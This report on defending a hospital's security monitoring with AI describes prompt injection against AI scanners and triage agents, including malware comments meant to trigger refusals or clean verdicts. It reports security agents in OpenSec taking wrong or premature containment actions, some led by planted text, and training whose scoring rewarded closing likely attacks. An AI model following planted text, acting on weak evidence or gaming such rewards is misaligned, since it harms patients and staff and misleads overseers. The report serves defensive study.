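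In June 2026, attackers tried to make models refuse to analyse malware. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes spyware in Python packages that a hospital laboratory might well install for genomics and related research. The malicious script opened with a long comment, which is text that the computer skips when it runs the code. The comment asked for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, so a scanner that gave a model the beginning of the file might receive a refusal instead of a verdict.

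Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) cites an analysis by another company, StepSecurity, in which the script instead opens with a request for a clean verdict. The attackers may have used more than one version. According to an analysis reproduced in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), such text could derail a poorly designed scanner, but conventional rules and behavioural detection still work. None of these accounts identifies a scanner that the text defeated. The company Endor Labs had the six packages that Raj examined quarantined within 30 minutes of publication.

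Laboratory work shows that text inside a program can mislead a model. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that adds unused text to a program, causing a model to misinterpret the code without changing what the program does. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier academic work had not examined defences for this setting. Repeated probing can also produce plausible cover stories, such as the false signs of legitimacy studied in *ALIBI* (2026). These look much less like an attack on the model than 38 fake error messages do.

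### Marking and filtering

Marking fields with tags takes little effort, and in Pandey and Bhujang's tests it greatly reduced the effect of false authority on labels. It did nothing against forged structure in the same task. One likely reason is that an attacker can imitate the tags, since they are also text. Software can convert the special characters in a log field so that a forged tag no longer works as a tag. Pandey and Bhujang recommend this but did not test it.

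Marking untrusted text also failed in tests on AI assistants doing office work. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Spotlighting, which marks such text with special characters or encodes it. Attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time with Spotlighting and 30.7% without a defence.

Filters are harder to use in security work because genuine evidence is full of commands and attack code that resemble injected instructions. *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that looks for statistically unusual text. It reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 45.8%, but also cut the model's accuracy on harmless security material from 91.5% to 75.0%.

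The hospital could instead use the filter to raise alerts. Hardly any patient booking an appointment has a reason to put instructions for an AI in a browser identification string. If the filter finds such text, the log store should keep the original and give the entry a higher risk score, so that a clumsy message meant to hide an attack would draw attention to it.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

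Ali and colleagues also trained a model for security work. They wrote five principles, including never carrying out commands found in the material under analysis and never playing down a threat because of text in it. The model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the revised versions. They then used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of good and bad answers to the same input and makes the good one more likely. A final stage lowered the probability of known unsafe answers.

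The average attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 4.3%, and the rate for messages in logs from 87.3% to 4.2%. Accuracy on harmless material rose to 95.1%. However, the test used 51,750 attack samples, the same size as the training set, and the paper does not describe keeping the two separate. The model may therefore have seen the test attacks during training.

A more useful figure is the success rate for attack types that the researchers left out of training. It was 7.9%, compared with 50.5% against a model that had received only general safety training. That is a large improvement, but about 1 message in 13 still worked. Ali and colleagues don't name the model they started from, so it's hard to tell from their result how much this training would improve a current one. A hospital that buys its triage model usually can't retrain it, but it can ask the vendor for results on attack types left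 out of training.

### Separating the reader from the decision-maker

Training makes a model less likely to follow hostile text, and when the model still does, isolation limits the effects. Wen and colleagues built AgentSys, which uses one model to make decisions and a temporary second model to read outside material.

Before the decision-maker calls a tool, it specifies the information it needs, such as a name and an email address. The tool's raw output goes only to the reader, which isn't given the user's request. The reader extracts the specified information and returns it in a structured format, or returns one of a fixed set of error codes if it can't. Ordinary software checks the format before anything reaches the decision-maker, and the system then discards the reader and everything it has read.

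The reader may need to use a tool itself. If the tool could change something, such as by sending a message, another model first checks whether the action fits the user's request. That model receives the request and the list of tool calls but none of the outside material. If it rejects the action, the system removes text that looks like instructions and restarts the reader, up to a fixed number of attempts.

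CaMeL, an earlier design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also gives outside material to a model that can't use tools, but it sets stricter rules on what that model may return and what the planning model may do with it. Wen and colleagues compared these systems on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. PIGuard, also in the table, is a filter that uses a trained classifier.

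| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Spotlighting | 35.2% | 59.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| AgentSys, complete | 0.8% | 64.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended assistant. A rival team measured that drop with a weak model, so the drop might be smaller with a current one. The full version of AgentSys kept the assistant as useful as before but processed about four times as much text.

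Isolation works partly because hostile text otherwise stays in the model's input for the rest of the job. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the hostile text appeared at the first call, 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third. A triage model that reads a hundred log entries in one conversation faces a similar risk.

Wen and colleagues also tested the design against attackers who knew about it. One attacker planted a request for the reader to add an extra item to the information it returned. When another model refined the messages after each failure, the success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. Such an attack can work partly because the software check confirms that the returned data has a valid format, but not that it contains only the declared items. The hospital's version should reject any item that the decision-maker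 did not request.

Even a requested item can contain hostile text, because an attacker can write a sentence where a name should be. The hospital doesn't need a language model to read most log fields, since ordinary software can extract times, internet addresses and error codes. Where it does need one, it can restrict the model's answers to numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list. The decision-maker can refer to a suspicious file as "file 3", while the analyst's screen shows the real name.

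The results from office tasks may not fully apply to triage. On AgentDojo, the attacker wants the assistant to do something, such as send money, and isolation makes this harder in several ways. An intruder at the hospital may only want the model to overlook an attack. If the reader had to return a verdict, it could wrongly return "benign" and still satisfy the required format. The reader should therefore report facts, such as which program started and which address it contacted, and leave the verdict to the decision-maker. It might still omit an important fact, so software should compare its answer with the raw record where possible. Isolation also doesn't limit what a misled decision-maker may do to the wrong computer.

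### Evidence for a benign verdict

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model name the log fields that support any benign verdict. Software can then check who could have written those fields. Suppose the request to the hospital's appointment website contains database commands, and its browser identification string contains a claim that an administrator approved the traffic. If the model cites that string as its reason for closing the alert, a fixed rule can reject the verdict, because anyone on the internet can write one.

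A real approval would be in the hospital's own list of authorised security tests, with the tester's address and the permitted hours. The software can check that list without using the model.

Nobody has measured how well this check works against hostile logs. The model could pass it by citing a genuine but irrelevant fact, such as the website returning a normal page, and ignoring the database commands. Kekatos and colleagues' citation check had the same gap, since it confirmed only that the cited evidence existed. For serious detections, Pandey and Bhujang would treat the model's output only as advice. The hospital could likewise let the model add information to an alert for a known attack pattern, but not close the alert.

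### Refusals, errors and missing verdicts

A refusal from the triage model needs its own outcome, separate from "benign" and "malicious". Zscaler warns that a scanner will let the malware through if it treats "no finding" or "refused to analyse" as clean. The weapons text in the Python packages was apparently meant to exploit this. Zscaler recommends escalating files that get either result and never clearing them.

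The same rule covers fake errors like Gaslight's. The software that runs the model tracks whether a session has expired or the memory is full, so the hospital should get that information from the software, not the model. If the model reports a failure that the software never recorded, the hospital should investigate, because the sample probably contains hostile text.

Escalating every refusal gives attackers another way to flood the analysts. A thousand log entries containing text that causes a refusal would roughly double the hospital's daily alerts. Before a refused file reaches an analyst, the hospital can scan it with conventional rules and run it in the sandbox, since neither relies on a language model. For a script, software can also remove the comments and submit the rest to the model again. This would have removed the weapons text from the spyware without changing what the code does,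 but it wouldn't remove messages stored in the working code, as Gaslight's were. The log store can group refused log entries that come from the same source or have nearly identical text, so an analyst can review each group as one case.

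## Combining layers so that one deception is not enough

Grouping refused log entries keeps the queue manageable, but some hostile text will still get an attack labelled benign, and some altered files will still get past the endpoint agent. The hospital therefore needs several layers, each able to catch what another misses. An extra layer helps less if it fails on the same attacks as the others.

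### When two layers count as two

Suppose a file sensor and a network sensor each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

missed by both = missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two sensors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. Real detectors' failures often overlap more than that. If 41.3% of the attacks that evaded the first sensor also evaded the second, as with malware and McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors, the two together would miss about 4%.

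A shared source of information has a similar effect. Suppose 5% of attacks get past both sensors because both rely on the same feed, which wrongly lists the attacker's server as harmless. If each sensor still misses 10% of attacks overall, the two together miss 5.3%. Adding the second sensor then cuts missed attacks by about half, instead of the nine tenths expected if the sensors failed independently.

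Besides feeds, the hospital's layers share a threat intelligence platform, which supplies information to the blocklist, the detection rules and the triage model. The same language model may summarise a report and later assess an alert that the report caused. Nearly every tool uses the same tables to match computers and accounts to people. A weakness in any of these can let an attack past several layers at once. Attackers also look for methods that get past every layer, whereas the 1% figure assumes that failures happen by chance.

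### A company with known attacks

Researchers usually test one layer at a time, but Canale tested whole chains of layers in the same simulated 200-employee company that was used to test behaviour sensors. The simulator imitates Google's infrastructure, based on Google's public descriptions. It has 343 laptops and workstations, 23 services running on 166 machines, and 35 kinds of log that record about 415,000 events a day in total.

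Canale added 26 types of attack, from a stolen login to a service that copies an entire database. The simulator also produces harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage. Because the simulator labels every event, Canale could identify which attacks each design found.

The main measure is the share of attacks a design finds before it raises ten false alerts a day. This limit represents the analysts' limited time, and applying it completely changes the ranking of the designs. The hand-written signatures that found 73% of attacks overall found none within the limit.

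### Adding up weak signals

Fusion combines several weak signals about the same person, device or service into one risk score. Each signal has a weight w between 0 and 1. When a signal arrives, the software updates the risk r, which starts at 0:

r becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Suppose the clerk's account logs in at an unusual hour and then opens a database it has never used, and each signal has a weight of 0.5. The first signal raises the risk to 0.5, and the second raises it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Canale's software raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two different rules contributed or a single signal weighed at least 0.5, so it would now raise one for the clerk's account.

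The risk score halves every six hours because harmless oddities also add to it. The simulated company had about 10 false alerts a day with a one-hour half-life and 120 with a 24-hour half-life. A short half-life helps slow intruders, so Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

The formula treats the signals as independent evidence, so an event that triggers two rules is counted twice. When Canale required the signals to come from different detectors, not just different rules, false alerts fell from 290 to 78 a day, while the share of attacks found fell only from 62% to 58%.

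A signal's weight also depends on how often its rule fires. If s is the score the detector gave and f is the number of times the rule fires in a day, then

w = s / (1 + f/10)

| Times the rule fires a day | Weight of a signal that scored 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 90 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.02 |

At 90 firings a day, a signal that scored 0.7 weighs only 0.07. Raising an alert would take 17 such signals in quick succession, from at least two rules. This discount mattered more than anything else Canale tried in the formula. Fusion found 62% of attacks with either this discount or a milder, logarithmic one, but it raised 30 false alerts a day with this one and 290 with the milder one. Within the budget of ten, it found 49% of attacks with this discount, 10% with the milder one and 2% when the scores were simply added up.

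Part of this advantage comes from comparing fusion with badly maintained rules. An experienced SOC adds exceptions for harmless activity that keeps triggering its rules, and rules with such exceptions found 52% of attacks within the budget. Fusion that used these rules along with records of normal behaviour found 63%.

### Following an attack between systems

An intruder who steals the clerk's password may log in to a file server and from there reach the patient records. Each system records something slightly odd, but no single account or machine looks odd enough. Canale's best design therefore keeps a graph of the people, devices and services that appear together in events. When it receives a signal about one of them, it adds 40% of the signal's weight to each neighbour in the graph.

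Suppose one signal about the clerk's account has a weight of 0.5, and the file server and the database each have one signal with a weight of 0.6. None of the three reaches the alert threshold of 0.7 alone. If the account is linked to both systems, each passes 0.24 to it, and its risk rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.71, which triggers an alert.

To measure what the links contribute, Canale kept the same attacks and signals and switched off only this sharing of risk. Within the budget of ten false alerts a day, the design found 81% of the 121 attacks that crossed several parts of the company, compared with 62% without links. The links made little difference for the 238 attacks that stayed in one part (66% with them and 63% without).

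Links also spread false suspicion, so Canale's software does not pass risk through anything with more than 150 neighbours. Otherwise, one popular service would connect almost everyone. At the hospital, a login shared by a large ward could exceed that limit, and an intruder using it would be harder to trace. Giving each nurse a separate login would help both the detection software and the auditors.

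The tables that record who owns what become critical for the same reason. When Canale removed the list of devices and their owners, a person's laptop and account became two entries, each with half the evidence. Fusion found about as many attacks as before but raised 51 false alerts a day instead of 31.

A missing source of logs did far more damage. When Canale removed the logs of what programs and services were doing on the company's production machines, the share of attacks found fell to 28% for all three methods, from 78% for fusion with links, 72% for fusion without them, and 69% for signatures. The methods work quite differently but depended on the same records, so running all three at the hospital would add little protection against an intruder who could switch off the endpoint agent.

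### Could an attacker silence a rule?

If a rule counts for less the more often it fires, someone who can make it fire often may be able to make it ineffective. In Canale's experiment, 300 new harmless programs a day hid nearly all the malicious ones from fusion. At 300 firings a day, even a signal with the maximum score of 1 weighs only about 0.03.

An attacker who already controlled a few of the hospital's computers could run hundreds of harmless new programs on them and then introduce the malicious one. That this would work is an inference, because the programs in the experiment came from ordinary employees and Canale did not test this attack. The first few programs would still have high weights, so a burst on one computer would raise an alert about it. Adding a few programs a day on many machines would be safer for the attacker, especially while the hospital was replacing its ward software.

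The hospital could count how many different computers trigger a rule instead of how many times it fires, so that one busy machine could not lower the rule's weight for everyone. It could also set a minimum weight for serious rules and alert an analyst when a rule's daily count jumps. Canale tested none of these measures. Some detectors should also stay outside fusion, since a file sensor that raised its own alerts still found 95% of the malicious programs in the same experiment.

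### What a language model removes from the queue

Even good fusion leaves false alerts, and a language model can remove most of them. Canale gave two Gemini models each alert that fusion without links produced, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts such as the employee's role and working hours. A model closed an alert by labelling it "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 70%. The scored period of the two simulated days contained 73 attacks, and fusion had detected 39 of them.

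An attack often causes several alerts, so closing one may not hide the attack. The last column of the table counts only attacks with no alerts left.

| Triage | False alerts a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, searching the logs itself | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |

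The models removed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that fusion had found. Hostile text caused little of this loss. In separate tests with and without planted instructions, it made the models discard at most one extra attack. Every event the models cited was real. Their mistake was mostly to look at genuine signs of an attack and judge them harmless, which checking citations cannot catch.

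The limits in the third row are a deterministic policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model that control what its output can cause. The software accepted a "benign" verdict only if the model's stated confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk was below 0.9. This recovered six of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alerts a day.

### Rewarding the wrong decision

A hospital might try to fix these errors by training a model on its own past alerts. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, first on correct answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

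A model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and nothing for sending it to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing a real attack and earned half a point for sending it to an analyst. If an alert has a chance p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p points on average, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. This scoring therefore rewards a model for closing alerts that have a one in three chance of being an attack, which few hospitals would knowingly tell an analyst to do.

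Canale tested the model on attack types left out of its training. After the first stage, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about these attacks. Reinforcement learning raised that figure in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of learning from correct answers instead reduced it to 13%.

The scoring may not be the whole explanation. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five reduced wrongful closures from 57% to 43% in one run but raised them from 68% to 70% in another. When training included every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% in the only run. The hospital can still ask a vendor what its training rewarded.

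The trained models also gave every answer a confidence of 90% because all their training examples had that value, so a fixed rule requiring 90% confidence never stopped them.

### Fixed rules before the model

Canale's recommended design leaves much less for the model to decide. A severe signal from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day goes straight to an analyst. All other signals go through fusion with links. If an alert's risk is 0.9 or more, the software sends it to an analyst without using the model. The model assesses only the remaining alerts and can close one only if its stated confidence is at least 90%.

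The detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks (61%) across three simulated two-day periods. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Whether the other 25 reached analysts depended on the model. Gemini 4 passed on all 25 and reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

| Model at the end of the design | Attacks that reached analysts | False alerts a day | Lost, of the 25 the model decided |
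|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 17.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 60% | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small model, one round of correct answers | 54% | 2.2 | 15 |
| Small model, with reinforcement learning added | 59% | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small model, two rounds of correct answers | 61% | 10.2 | 0 |

The small model with the fewest false alerts missed the most attacks. A hospital that compared products only by how much they shortened the alert queue would have picked it.

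In this design, Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert. Most of the improvement came from fusion with links, which raises alerts about several of the accounts and machines an attack touches. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when placed after fusion without links and 67% when placed after fusion with links, with 3.3 false alerts a day in both cases. The confidence rule prevented four missed attacks across the three periods. Skipping the model for high-risk alerts reduced model calls by 19% and changed no outcomes, because the rules would have overruled the model anyway.

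The extra alerts also gave some protection against deliberate deception, because an attacker who adapted cover stories to the model's verdicts could not rewrite every alert about an attack.

### New attacks, larger networks and real logs

The same design missed 82 of the 209 attacks before any model saw them. The perfect score on the other 25 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that loses one such attack in ten would still lose none of 25 about 7% of the time. After fixing the design, Canale generated three new periods, in which Gemini 4 lost four attacks. The design kept 57% of all attacks in those periods, again with 5.8 false alerts a day.

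New kinds of attack are a much larger problem. Canale had adjusted the detection rules using 16 of the 26 attack types. In the original three periods, the design found 113 of 128 attacks of those types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten types (17%). Gemini 4 changed neither figure because it can only judge alerts that the earlier stages raise. The layers failed together here because they depended on rules and records of behaviour that did not cover the new attacks.

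An organization's size also affects detection. When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, one of the fusion designs found 32% of attacks within the budget, down from 62%. The number of false alerts from fusion hardly grew, but each attack was ranked against ten times as much harmless activity, so fewer attacks came near the top of the list. The hospital has almost 15 times as many computers as the original company.

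The simulation was also easier to defend than a real network in other ways. It recorded every system and had complete ownership tables, which few hospitals could match. It also contained about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, so nearly every case an analyst opened was real. At the hospital, with perhaps a few serious attacks a year, 5.8 false alerts a day would make up almost the whole queue.

On real records, the designs found almost nothing. In the Los Alamos login data, signals about first-time logins were so frequent that each was given a weight of only about 0.0003. Fusion raised three alerts a day, all false. After Canale added a model trained to recognise unusual connections, fusion raised one correct alert, for an account involved in 19 of the 169 attacks.

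Canale also used detailed records from one real computer during staged attacks. Fusion with links detected all three labelled attacks within minutes, but it raised 109 false alerts a day. When limited to ten false alerts a day, no design detected any of the attacks. Detectors built specially for such records might do better, but Canale did not test them.

These results are stronger evidence for the order of the layers than for the percentages. Linking evidence helps when an attack leaves traces in several systems. Fixed rules can keep a model from mistakenly dismissing an attack that has been detected, but neither method helps if no sensor registers the attack.

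### Decoys

A decoy is a file, login or server with no legitimate use, planted to reveal intruders. The hospital could put a password for a nonexistent patient records server in a folder on the finance network, and raise an alert if anyone tries it. Hardly any of the hospital's million daily events would involve the password, so the decoy would produce few of the false alarms that low base rates cause in other detectors. A decoy also does not depend on judging whether a file or log entry looks malicious, so an attack that gets past the sensors and the triage model can still set it off.

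AI attackers seem easy to catch with decoys. The white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3, describes a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 models a set of 174 snapshots of file listings, web traffic and similar material, and asked what looked worth attacking. The models chose to attack decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 people in an earlier study. When a model's reasoning showed that it had recognized a decoy as a trap, it still attacked it 73% of the time.

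The models were also better than people at finding real weaknesses, with a success rate of 77.6% against 44%. Decoys made the people 22% less likely to go after real weaknesses but did not have this effect on the models. The hospital can thus use a decoy to detect that an AI attacker is inside, but it should assume that the attack on its real systems continues.

A model risks nothing by choosing a line in a questionnaire, whereas a real intruder risks discovery. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single step, without tools or memory, and that the study covered only the search for targets.

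Horizon3 also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security testing. Its chief executive, Snehal Antani, has made stronger claims than the study does. In Big Technology's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, an interview that Horizon3 sponsored, Antani said that AI takes the bait 92% of the time, but only the four most easily fooled models reached that rate. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* quotes Antani as saying that decoys and a fast response can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". In the same article, Antani conceded that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy, and recommended other controls as well.

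Results are more mixed in tests with working attackers. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, describes 773 runs in which seven models attacked a test environment in Amazon's cloud for up to two hours. With ordinary decoys, attackers still achieved at least one of their goals, such as reading protected data, in 70 of 71 runs. After Tracebit added nine kinds of trap, including false documents and tasks designed to waste time, attackers succeeded in only 13 of 70 runs, though OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in 8 of 10. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive.

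One of the most effective traps was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. For four of the models, it reduced successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. A hospital that planted such a report would have to keep it out of its own reference store, or the report might mislead its triage model too.

An attacker who knows what to look for is much harder to fool. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested AI attackers against well-known open-source honeypots, which are decoy servers that imitate real services. Without help, the attackers correctly identified 19% of the honeypots. When their instructions explained the known signs of a honeypot, they identified 97%, and they mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both groups had seen nearly the same evidence, so the instructions helped mainly by explaining how to interpret it.

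This seems to conflict with an earlier Tracebit experiment that hrbrmstr describes, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. The results may differ because a general warning gives attackers reason to distrust real targets too, whereas a list of signs helps them distinguish decoys from real targets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organisations prefer not to reveal that they use decoys, although there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know decoys are in use. The hospital could announce that it uses decoys without saying what they are. A fake password in the hospital's own format also has fewer published signs to give it away than a standard honeypot.

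Attackers can also target the decoys themselves. Cordeiro and colleagues found that an attacker could disable one honeypot while basic checks still showed it as running, and could make a second honeypot report false information. The hospital should test its decoys by setting them off regularly, not just by checking that they respond to a connection.

As a rough estimate, if intruders touched a decoy in half of the attacks that Canale's design misses, missed attacks would fall from 12% to 6% for familiar types and from 83% to about 41% for new ones. Nobody has measured the real share, and it would be lower for an attacker who recognised the decoys. Decoy alerts should bypass the discount for frequent signals. Otherwise, an intruder who recognised a decoy could set it off hundreds of times until the next alert counted for almost nothing. The log store can group repeated alerts from one computer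 into a single case so that the intruder cannot flood the analysts.

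## Deciding which actions may run without a person

Suppose someone tries the decoy password from a finance office computer at 3 a.m. There are few harmless explanations, so the hospital's software should respond before the analysts arrive in the morning. It could isolate the computer, lock the clerk's account, disconnect the finance network, or cut off the patient-records server in case the intruder gets that far. The evidence is the same for all four actions, but a clerk would lose a few hours of work if the software wrongly isolated the computer, while cutting off the records server could stop admissions. The hospital has to decide separately whether each action may run without a person, and it will make better decisions before an attack than during one.

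### Sorting actions in advance

For each action and target, the hospital can estimate how much harm a mistake would do, how completely staff could undo the action, and how much an attacker would gain while a person decides. It should also check whether an outsider could trigger the action. For example, many systems lock an account after several failed logins, so anyone who knows a doctor's user name can lock that doctor out.

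| Action | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Attacker's gain from a 15-minute wait | Can an outsider provoke it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | Low | Yes, in minutes | High | With some effort | Software |
| Isolate a ward laptop | Low if a spare is nearby | Yes, in minutes | High | With some effort | Software, within limits |
| Block a week-old domain no hospital computer has used | Very low | Yes | Moderate | Easily | Software, for a few days |
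| Block a supplier's update server | High after a day | Mostly | Moderate | Easily, with a false report | An analyst |
| Lock a doctor's account | High during a shift | Yes | High | Easily, with failed logins | An analyst |
| Cut off the patient-records server | Very high | Slowly | High | With some effort | An analyst and a senior doctor |
| Wipe a computer | Moderate | No | Low | With some effort | An analyst |

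Wiping a disk can wait for a person's approval because isolation has already cut the intruder off, and wiping could destroy evidence that the analysts need.

Government advice supports this kind of sorting but leaves room for interpretation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also recommends human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which include isolating a laptop. The two recommendations are compatible only if a person can approve a whole class of actions in advance.

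*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter and advises using AI agents only for low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. The hospital can follow this advice and still isolate laptops automatically if a fixed playbook determines and carries out the response. A language model may still supply some of the evidence.

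### How likely an attack has to be

Let p be the probability that an alert is about a real attack. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no attack, and L the loss that acting now would prevent if there is one. Acting costs (1 − p)C on average, because it does harm only when the alert is false. Waiting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore better when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

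L is the loss that acting now prevents, compared with waiting for a person. It may be much less than the total damage an attack could do. The table gives invented figures for the hospital, in hours of lost staff time.

| Situation | C | L | Isolate if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward laptop, spare nearby | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Ward laptop, no other machine on the ward working | 38 | 38 | 50% |
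| Records server, analyst available within 15 minutes | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Records server, no analyst until morning | 4,000 | 20,000 | 17% |

Of every 20 laptops isolated at exactly the 5% threshold, 19 would be clean. Those 19 mistakes would take up 38 staff-hours, exactly as many as the one correct isolation saves. Many of the hospital's alerts would still fall below the threshold, since only about 1% of its raw alerts are real.

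For the records server, C is based on the assumption that 1,000 staff would work on paper for four hours while technicians checked and restarted the connected systems. If an analyst can decide within 15 minutes, software should act alone only when the estimated chance of an attack is at least 80%. If nobody will look until morning, the threshold falls to 17%, and at that level the software would cut off every patient record in the hospital. Few hospitals would accept that, and they would be right, because staff-hours don't measure the harm to a patient whose allergy nobody could look up. Paying an analyst to be on call is better than letting software act at 17%.

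The probabilities are also uncertain. Earlier tests showed that a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide, so the hospital would need to measure how often alerts with a given score are real. With a few serious attacks a year, this could take decades for the records server. The hospital can still use the formula to rank actions and see which changes matter, such as keeping a spare laptop on every ward.

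### When the attacker supplies the evidence

The formula fails when an attacker wants the hospital to act. An intruder could leave the same suspicious but harmless program on 200 clean ward laptops. If the software estimated a 90% chance that each laptop was under attack, all 200 would be far above the 5% threshold, and the hospital would disconnect its own wards. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists this among an attacker's goals and calls it a self-inflicted denial of service.

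A cap on automatic actions limits the damage even when nobody knows whether the evidence is genuine:

worst loss from wrong actions = cap × highest cost of one action

The hospital needs to limit how many laptops the software may isolate on each ward, as well as in total, so that every ward keeps some working machines. If the total limit is ten ward laptops and each mistake takes up 2 staff-hours, ten mistakes would take up 20 staff-hours. But if all ten laptops were on the same ward, each mistake could take up 38 staff-hours, and the total could reach 380.

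Koutidis and colleagues' system limits how many actions it takes in each cycle and waits before repeating an action on the same target. This slows an attacker down, but a limit of ten isolations an hour still allows 240 a day, and all 240 laptops could be offline at once if nobody reconnected them. The hospital should therefore cap how many laptops can be isolated at once. If each isolation ends after an hour, the hospital also needs a daily limit, because an attacker could keep triggering new ones. With a limit of 30 a day, the most it could lose is 60 staff-hours a day.

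The cap must count affected computers rather than commands, because one command can block a domain on all 5,000 of the hospital's computers.

A cap can delay the response to a real attack. If 200 ward laptops were infected and the software could isolate only ten, the other 190 would have to wait for a person, and up to 7,220 staff-hours could be lost. Isolating 200 clean laptops could waste about as many (7,600), because most wards would have no working machine. The alerts would look the same in both cases, but an analyst might soon tell them apart by phoning two or three wards. The software should therefore call someone well before it reaches the cap and have an order ready for them to approve that isolates the remaining laptops.

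An attacker may also use up the cap by triggering automatic actions on harmless machines before starting the real attack. Reserving part of the cap for alerts that are hard to fake from outside, such as those from decoys, would make this more difficult.

### Language models that act too early

Fixed limits matter more if a language model chooses the actions. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to simulated attacks that began with a phishing email and progressed to stolen logins, movement between machines and attempted data theft. Each model faced 40 attacks, which Barnes calls episodes, and had 15 steps to respond to each. It could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a domain or reset an account. The attack continued while the model investigated, and some of the material it read contained text meant to mislead it.

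| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with wrong containment | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The models found the real threat whenever they acted, but they usually took containment action against something harmless as well. In 15% to 25% of episodes, planted text that fitted the incident led them to act on a name that appeared only in that text.

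Claude's lower overall mistake rate came mostly from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing, although each involved a real attack. In the 25 episodes where it acted, it made at least one mistake in 18, or 72%. The corresponding shares were 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 83% for GPT-5.2. Barnes considers Claude partly calibrated because it waited longer and made fewer mistakes, but these figures suggest a less favorable assessment.

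A test's scoring can hide this problem. Here, a model gained 1 point for a correct containment and lost half a point for a wrong one. With C = 0.5 and L = 1, the formula gives a threshold of one third, and a limit on the total penalty further reduced the points lost for additional mistakes. DeepSeek had the highest total score and Claude the lowest. Nobody had trained these four models on this scoring, so it doesn't explain their behaviour, but a hospital that trained its own agent this way would teach it to act on weak evidence.

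Each model ran only 40 episodes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use those tools. Barnes published the results in January 2026, and all four models now have more capable successors.

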